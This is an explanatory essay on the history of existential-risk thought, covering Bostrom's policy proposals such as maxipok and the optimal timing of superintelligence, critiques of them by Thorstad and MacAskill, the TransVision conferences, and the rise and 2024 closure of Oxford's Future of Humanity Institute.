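Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent the development of a feasible and profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanobots could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the speed and order of inventions, a point Yudkowsky had already raised on the Extropians list. Bostrom called his policy *differential technological development*, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

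In biotechnology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. Bostrom considered an advance neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, but an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" made it. Rival governments would disagree about which countries are responsible.

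He also favoured surveillance because it would make rules easier to enforce. It could also serve the kind of stable world dictatorship he had listed among the crunches. Bostrom acknowledged that dictators might use it and endorsed the writer David Brin's proposal that citizens be able to watch the agencies that watch them.

Bostrom argued that superintelligence should be developed before nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, he reasoned, and getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. A superintelligence, however, could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way.

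Some invented figures show what the argument assumes. Let each technology carry a 20% risk of disaster, and let a successful superintelligence cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. The chance of surviving both is then:

- with superintelligence first, 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%;
- with nanotechnology first, 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%.

But suppose the extra years let researchers cut the risk from superintelligence to 5% as well. Putting nanotechnology first then also gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, so putting superintelligence first no longer has an advantage. Bostrom's order is right only if superintelligence will arrive eventually, if a successful one would help with other dangers, and if waiting would not make it much safer. He defended the first two premises but said little about the third, although Leitl had raised that point when he asked Yudkowsky to wait.

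### Force against a state that refuses

Bostrom's proposal most open to abuse is to coerce countries that will not cooperate. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. Dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a defence against them, designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He argued that sooner or later someone will release a replicator that destroys the biosphere. Most nations might agree to temporary, thoroughly monitored limits on the use of assemblers. They should first try to persuade and pressure the others, and if everything else failed, they would have to threaten or use force.

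In such a case, he wrote, the duty to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides national sovereignty. He would treat a country's decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody. The coalition also could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

The argument is persuasive in his example because Bostrom stipulates the facts, but a real government would have only a forecast. Because Bostrom treats risk as subjective, a state could start a war over an imaginary threat and still be following his advice. A hostile government could use the same reasoning as a pretext. An attack on a nuclear power might also cause a nuclear holocaust, which is the second entry on his list of bangs.

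Bostrom accepted force only as a last resort, when inaction would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". He thought it should be no greater than necessary, and that the coalition might owe compensation to the people of the country it attacked, many of whom would bear little or no blame. But he did not specify a minimum probability or name an independent body to judge the evidence, so the country that wants to attack could also decide whether the conditions are met.

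### Maxipok

Bostrom summed up his priorities in a rule he called *maxipok*, which is to maximize the chance of an "okay" outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. He described it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some existential risk will always remain. For example, a vacuum collapse in a distant galaxy could already be on its way to us. The worst possible result of every action is therefore extinction. Someone following maximin would have to choose the action that is best if the world is about to end, which Bostrom thought would mean partying. Maxipok avoids this by comparing how likely disaster is under each action.

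But it leaves out how good the okay outcomes are. Take a world with a 75% chance of an okay outcome, and give that outcome a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. People can either make the world slightly safer or make the okay outcomes 10% better:

| Choice | Chance of an okay outcome | Value if okay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Make it safer | 76% | 1 | 0.76 |
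| Make it better | 75% | 1.1 | 0.825 |

Someone following maxipok would choose safety and gain 0.01, although improving the outcome would add 0.075. Even a 1.4% improvement would add more than the extra percentage point of safety. So maxipok is a good guide only if okay outcomes are close in value, or if nobody can do much to improve them.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this objection. They split the benefit of an action into two parts, making catastrophe less likely and improving the future if no catastrophe happens. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would reduce the value of the future by 5%. Forming it would be the better choice under maxipok, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

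The rule would be safe if almost all possible futures were either excellent or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom acknowledging that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a civilisation may never discover what is good, or may not care. It may also divide space among groups with different values, so that only some of that space is used well. They expect that some institutions and values could become permanent this century, possibly with the help of advanced AI, and that people could improve these arrangements without preventing any existential catastrophe.

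A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures might leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Maxipok would cover these arrangements because they would already count as existential catastrophes. This reply narrows the disagreement, but it doesn't address arrangements that lose only 5% of the future's potential value. Identifying in advance which arrangements are bad enough to count would also require a lot of moral knowledge.

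### Astronomical stakes

The best-known argument for putting safety first is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If future people could settle other star systems, every delay in getting there would mean that an enormous number of possible people never live. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should still care far more about safety than speed, because a delay loses a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years at a steady value, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi quote him as saying that, for this kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four".

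In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are at stake. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this calculation leaves out the risks of later centuries. He points out that even if humanity escapes disaster now, it must also escape it in each of the next ten million centuries for all those lives to be lived. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century.

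*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, contains a simple model. Let each century be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century, *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, so removing all of it adds only the value of one century. Bostrom's high estimate of the danger doesn't make prevention more valuable if the danger continues, because those who survive this century probably won't survive for long.

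The background danger can also change how spending on one risk compares with spending on other causes. Thorstad re-examined a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk of biological catastrophe. One of their models put the cost at about 12 cents to 5 dollars per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% in every century, the cost rises to between 50 and 200 dollars, a range that includes the roughly 100 dollars Thorstad uses as a benchmark for good global health charities.

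The benefit of prevention is astronomical again if the danger is high now but soon becomes very low and stays there. Thorstad calls this idea the *time of perils* hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is weak. Bostrom hinted at a version of it in his 2002 paper, where he described humankind as approaching "a critical phase" and hoped that superintelligence would reduce many other risks. The largest estimates of prevention's value therefore depend on a forecast of lasting safety as well as on the size of the future.

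### Delay and the people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* gives possible future people the same weight as present ones. In 2002 Bostrom had left open whether to give special weight to people already alive, most of whom would not live to see a slow transition.

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper takes a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a patient's decision about risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Waiting is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

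He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. Suppose a successful superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the figure to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

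(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, an option Bostrom models too, so he is not advising them to accept a 97% risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives a little over nine years. He summarizes the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers can test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or become a permanent ban, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

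The 97% threshold depends on treating lives as interchangeable. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be acceptable under the same calculation, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Many people who would accept a risk shared equally by everyone would call that launch mass murder, but the two cases have the same value in the model.

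In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He had earlier written that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking an older argument of Bostrom's literally as a guide to policy, and he thinks the worry applies even more strongly to this one.

The two arguments support opposite conclusions because they are based on the interests of different people. If future generations count equally, ordinary deaths are a weak reason not to wait, and the main drawback of delay is the other existential risks that people face in the meantime. Much longer delays could then be worthwhile. Bostrom wrote, when introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, that he had planned to analyse the timing from that perspective too, but had left it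 for future work "which might never get done".

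## What did later TransVisions and the Future of Humanity Institute make of the idea?

The WTA wrote existential risk into its official texts but gave it little time at its conferences. From 2003 to 2010, most TransVision speakers announced talks on enhancement, life extension and bioethics. Bostrom took the idea to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005.

### Yale, 2003

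*Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003) listed about fifty talks under the theme "The Adaptable Human Body". Speakers planned to cover cloning, disability, fairness in sport, the legal status of machines, and whether living forever would be a blessing.

Only a few of the abstracts concern dangers to society as a whole. Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, warned that engineers might go from the first assembler to the first desktop "nanofactory" within weeks, and that the changes "could be extremely disruptive". He called for thorough preparation but did not mention extinction. Michael Anissimov, a student who volunteered for the Singularity Institute, planned to discuss the consequences of smarter-than-human intelligence and how transhumanists could "raise the probability of a positive outcome". That goal is close to maxipok, although he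 did not describe the bad outcome. José Cordeiro, a Venezuelan engineer, asked whether humanity would survive long enough to become transhuman, but he was worried about poverty and dictators.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had both written about extinction, chose other subjects. Yudkowsky's title was "Posthumanity: A Nice Place To Live?" Bostrom defended the dignity of posthumans and mentioned disaster only when he said that people would probably become posthuman "provided a species-destroying catastrophe is avoided".

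The physicist Mark Gubrud, whose work on arms races Bostrom had used in 2002, came as a critic. In "A Humanist Response to Transhumanism" he argued that it is irrational and immoral to see any nonhuman form as a desirable replacement for our species, and that nobody can describe moving a person into another body without invoking the supernatural. If Gubrud was right, everyone would have died in a world where uploads had replaced them, however well the uploads were doing. Bostrom's definition would not necessarily count that world as a disaster, an objection Torres also raised twelve years later.

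The Yale speakers who discussed the risks of biotechnology meant risks to patients and children, and none of the abstracts treats biotechnology as a weapon. William Grey, a philosopher, examined the objection that changing a future person's genes exposes that person to serious risk without consent. Dorothy Wertz reviewed 21 arguments against human reproductive cloning and concluded that only the one about safety was valid. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, promised to show that opponents' fears of genetically engineering people were exaggerated or mistaken.

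### Toronto, Caracas and Helsinki

In *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, Bailey (2004) reported no talk on catastrophe at the 2004 conference in Toronto, though he described only some of the sessions. He put attendance at about 125 and described talks on reversing ageing, replacing worn-out mitochondria, and choosing embryos with genes for honesty. Robin Hanson, who had named the Great Filter, spoke about why rational people should not disagree. Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, gave the talk closest to Bostrom's policy proposals. It was about "sousveillance", in which citizens turn their own cameras on those who watch them. Bostrom had endorsed a similar idea as a check on surveillance, but Mann's examples were shop clerks and security guards.

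Less is known about TransVision 2005, held in Caracas that July. When Fight Aging! published *Reminder, TransVision 2005 Registration* (2005), the organisers had confirmed participants from 21 countries and were still inviting proposals for talks. The closing keynote surveyed transhumanism and bioethics, and the Future of Humanity Institute later listed it on its website in *Transhumanism and Bioethics* (2015).

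By the Helsinki meeting of August 2006, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg both worked at FHI. Neither mentioned extinction in his entry in the *Speaker abstracts* for the fifteen talks. Bostrom offered a way to use evolutionary reasoning to find safe enhancements. Sandberg planned to model how drugs, implants and software that improve thinking might change society, including which would make it less stable.

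The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge wrote the gloomiest of the fifteen abstracts. He said that civilisation was doomed, and cited the collapse of birth rates in most rich countries as proof. He also listed resource depletion, global warming, weapons of mass destruction and a slowdown in science, and called on transhumanists to lead the way to a new civilisation. In Bostrom's terms this would be a crunch if the decline were permanent. But low birth rates do not prove that it would be permanent, since people could have more children later. Bostrom had dismissed a similar worry about breeding because other changes would overtake it.

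### Chicago and Milan

The organisers of the Chicago meeting in July 2007 chose the theme "Transhumanity Saving Humanity". In *TransVision 2007*, Vita-More (2007) announced that speakers would explain how technology could solve humanity's "grand challenges", and named health, the environment and space. AI appeared on the second day, between alternative energy and robotics. Bostrom was on the list of speakers, without a title.

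Philippe van Nedervelde spoke about existential risk on behalf of the Lifeboat Foundation, which aims to save humanity from such risks. Cannon (2007) took notes on the talk in *TransVision Thursday Afternoon Session 2*. Van Nedervelde listed asteroids, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, a stray black hole, hostile aliens, nuclear war, a pathogen engineered as a weapon, AI that goes wrong, and nanotechnology weapons. He thought nanotechnology weapons would dwarf present weapons of mass destruction, and he worried about single individuals with the power to kill on a huge scale. His remedies included monitoring people's mental health and behaviour.

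Other speakers in Chicago were more hopeful. In Reason's *Would you give up your immortality* (2007), Bailey reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected our machine descendants to spread through the universe, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected most people to have merged with technology by 2030. He recorded no warning about AI from either man. The futurist Jerome Glenn listed man-made pandemics, water shortages and organised crime among fifteen global challenges.

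Michael Ekstract, a magazine editor, asked the audience whether they would give up their own immortality to ensure that a posthuman world succeeded. Bailey thought the answer was obviously yes. Bostrom's two later arguments about delay concern the same choice but support different answers, so the answer is less obvious than Bailey thought.

The 2010 meeting in Milan was no longer official. Prisco (2010), in *TransVision 2010, October 22-24 in Milan*, explained that Humanity+, as the WTA was now called, had let the organisers use the title but had no part in the event. No talk in the *Transvision 2010* schedule has existential risk in its title. The third day was for "the big picture", by which the organisers meant spreading to the stars with "our AI mind children". Eugen Leitl, who had urged Yudkowsky to slow down in 2001, spoke about why cryonics had failed, and Sandberg spoke about the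 thermodynamics of advanced civilisations. Titles are weak evidence of what people said, and the schedule lists none for several speakers, but the organisers clearly did not build the programme around danger.

### What the association put in writing

The WTA put more weight on danger in its publications. It published version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, written by Bostrom (2003). Two of the 36 questions are about whether future technologies could cause our extinction and what people should do about it. Bostrom answered "Yes" to the first, repeated his 2002 definition almost word for word, and said that transhumanists recognise "a moral duty" to promote efforts to reduce existential risks.

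Bostrom discussed nanotechnology weapons first, then biological warfare, AI, nuclear war and unknown dangers. In his 2002 paper he had put nuclear war second and engineered pathogens fifth. He did not call the new order a ranking, but he had new evidence about biological threats. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook in New York had built the polio virus from scratch, using a genetic sequence available on the internet. Mice injected with the virus became paralysed and died. The experiment showed that someone with a laboratory could make a known virus without a sample of it, but not that anyone could design a virus capable of killing everybody.

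Bostrom wrote that neither existing AI systems nor their near-term successors threatened human existence. He also described the danger that the first superintelligence, even without malfunctioning, might serve only its programmers or the company that paid for it. He counted this as an existential risk even if nobody died, because only a tiny fraction of people would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity.

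Bostrom also changed his estimate of total risk. He now called a probability below 20% "unduly optimistic", where he had drawn the line at 25% a year earlier, and he gave no reason for the difference. He did make it clearer that he meant the chance of a disaster happening before people get the opportunity to become posthuman.

The revised Declaration of March 2009 made reducing existential risks an urgent priority, but in the same sentence it gave equal rank to preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving foresight and wisdom.

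### The 2006 Singularity Summit

Bostrom gave his fullest talk on existential risk from these years at the 2006 Singularity Summit, held by the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) is the transcript. Bostrom repeated the 2002 definition and the four classes, but he had already added the "transgenerational" level that later appeared in his 2008 book, so ageing did not count as an existential risk.

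He now listed badly programmed superintelligence second among the bangs, after nanotechnology weapons; it had been fourth in 2002. He warned that his choice of entries was partly arbitrary and that the list did not show which risks were greatest at the time, since nobody yet had nanotechnology weapons.

Bostrom was also franker about the numbers. He quoted John Leslie's estimate of a 30% risk over 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% over a century, and his own 25%, and said that all of them were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He noted that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it, but he still treated their agreement as meaningful. It is weak evidence, because a few self-selected writers would probably call the risk high whether or not it was.

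To explain why the public neglects the subject, he described an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He suggested that if people barely notice a hundredfold difference in the number of birds, they may also fail to notice how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster.

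When asked what to do, Bostrom mainly answered that nobody really knew, because a measure that looks helpful may increase the risk. He therefore recommended research on methods and on particular dangers, to be done by new communities of scholars and new institutions like the one he was by then running.

### How the institute began

James Martin, a technology entrepreneur turned futurist, funded FHI. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, a small part of which paid for a few researchers for three years.

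Some of the Future of Humanity Institute's people came from transhumanism. Bostrom had co-founded the WTA. Sandberg, one of his first hires, was a fellow member of the Extropians list and had reported on the 1999 TransVision in Stockholm. The institute treated TransVision talks as part of its work, and its website lists Sandberg's Helsinki talk in the entry *Cognitive Divide or a Mind-Meld?* (2015).

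That is continuity of people and ideas. Showing that FHI descended from the WTA as an institution would require evidence that the association founded, funded or governed it, and the two main histories contain no such evidence about its founding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, credits Martin, his school at Oxford, and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared its offices with the institute. He estimates that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of the institute's money came through Martin's school, 20% from the insurer Amlin, and 20% from private donors. Some of those donors may have been transhumanists, but Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy housed the institute and employed its staff.

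In its first years, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) resembled TransVision more than its later reputation suggests. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancement. Global catastrophic risk was one of four linked programmes, according to the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### The 2008 conference

The institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, and launched the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* on the opening night. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page lists 21 lectures. Six involved people from earlier TransVision programmes: Yudkowsky gave two, Hanson and Hughes gave one each, and Treder and Sandberg each gave one with colleagues. Specialists in subjects such as nuclear terrorism, comets, influenza and climate gave most of the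 other fifteen.

The mix of topics in Oxford was new. TransVision had covered nanotechnology weapons alongside cryonics and performance art, whereas in Oxford Treder's lecture on molecular manufacturing was in the same session as one on climate change. Hughes, by then a leading figure in the WTA, lectured on how to avoid "millennialist" biases, the habit of fitting the future into stories of apocalypse or salvation.

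Journalists still connected FHI with transhumanism. In passages reprinted in IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008), CNN introduced Bostrom as both FHI's director and a leading transhumanist thinker. Bostrom chaired the IEET at the time.

### What the participants expected

During the conference, the organisers circulated an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The table gives the median answers and shows where each danger appears in Bostrom's 2002 list.

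| Danger | Place in 2002 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 5 | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 6 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 9 | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Nuclear war falls below AI and engineered pandemics as a cause of extinction, the main difference from 2002. AI rises to equal nanotechnology weapons, and the order is otherwise the same. Participants also gave a 4% risk of extinction from all wars combined, a category that overlaps with others.

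Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough estimate of how likely participants thought a disaster that killed a billion people would be to kill everyone. The result is 100% for AI, 50% for nanotechnology weapons, 20% for an engineered pandemic, 10% for nuclear war, and 1% for a natural pandemic. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any participant's view. But they show why someone who cares about extinction above all would rank the dangers differently from someone who counts deaths. For example, participants rated a natural pandemic the most likely of the six to kill a million people but the least likely to end humanity.

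The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. This is not directly comparable with Bostrom's 25% from 2002, which had no date and included disasters that leave survivors. Several participants suggested that the survey had left out one such disaster, a totalitarian world government.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people meant a blank as zero. They did not report how many people replied. People who attend a four-day conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than other experts do.

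The participants also disagreed about policy. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, as Joy had. Others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got the technology first, which is closer to Bostrom's preference for "responsible" countries. They agreed more about biology, where many wanted better defences against misuse.

### The turn to AI, and the closure

By 2010 the work on enhancement was ending because, Sandberg explains, its likely effect over the coming years looked minor beside catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). His 2002 paper had given the subject one short paragraph. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 it started a group on AI governance, which became its largest team.

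The Future of Humanity Institute also had specialists in the other two technologies from the 2002 paper. Eric Drexler, whose book had introduced molecular manufacturing, joined in 2011. A team working on biological risks advised policymakers, including at the United Nations convention on biological weapons. Two researchers compiled a record of pathogens that had escaped from laboratories.

Researchers at FHI also tested parts of Bostrom's early argument. At the 2006 summit he had reasoned that natural dangers were unlikely to kill everyone in the next hundred years, since humans had survived them for so long. Observation selection effects weaken that inference. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to estimate an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Sandberg thinks they made a strong case that the risks people create are higher. Ord's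 *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wide audience.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The funder Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of that remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

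Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get access to one small grant the university had already approved. More seriously, Ough reports that a team forecasting the spread of COVID-19 was offered money to cover the whole world but could not expand, because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept.

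Ough also found critics among former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but faulted him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Some of the offences were small, such as failing to cancel a guest's SIM card and leaving the faculty with the bill. The university answered Ough's detailed questions only with the general statement it had already issued. In none of these accounts is a dispute about existential risk itself the reason for the closure, but the faculty hasn't given its own explanation, so outsiders can't rule out that its members thought little of the subject.
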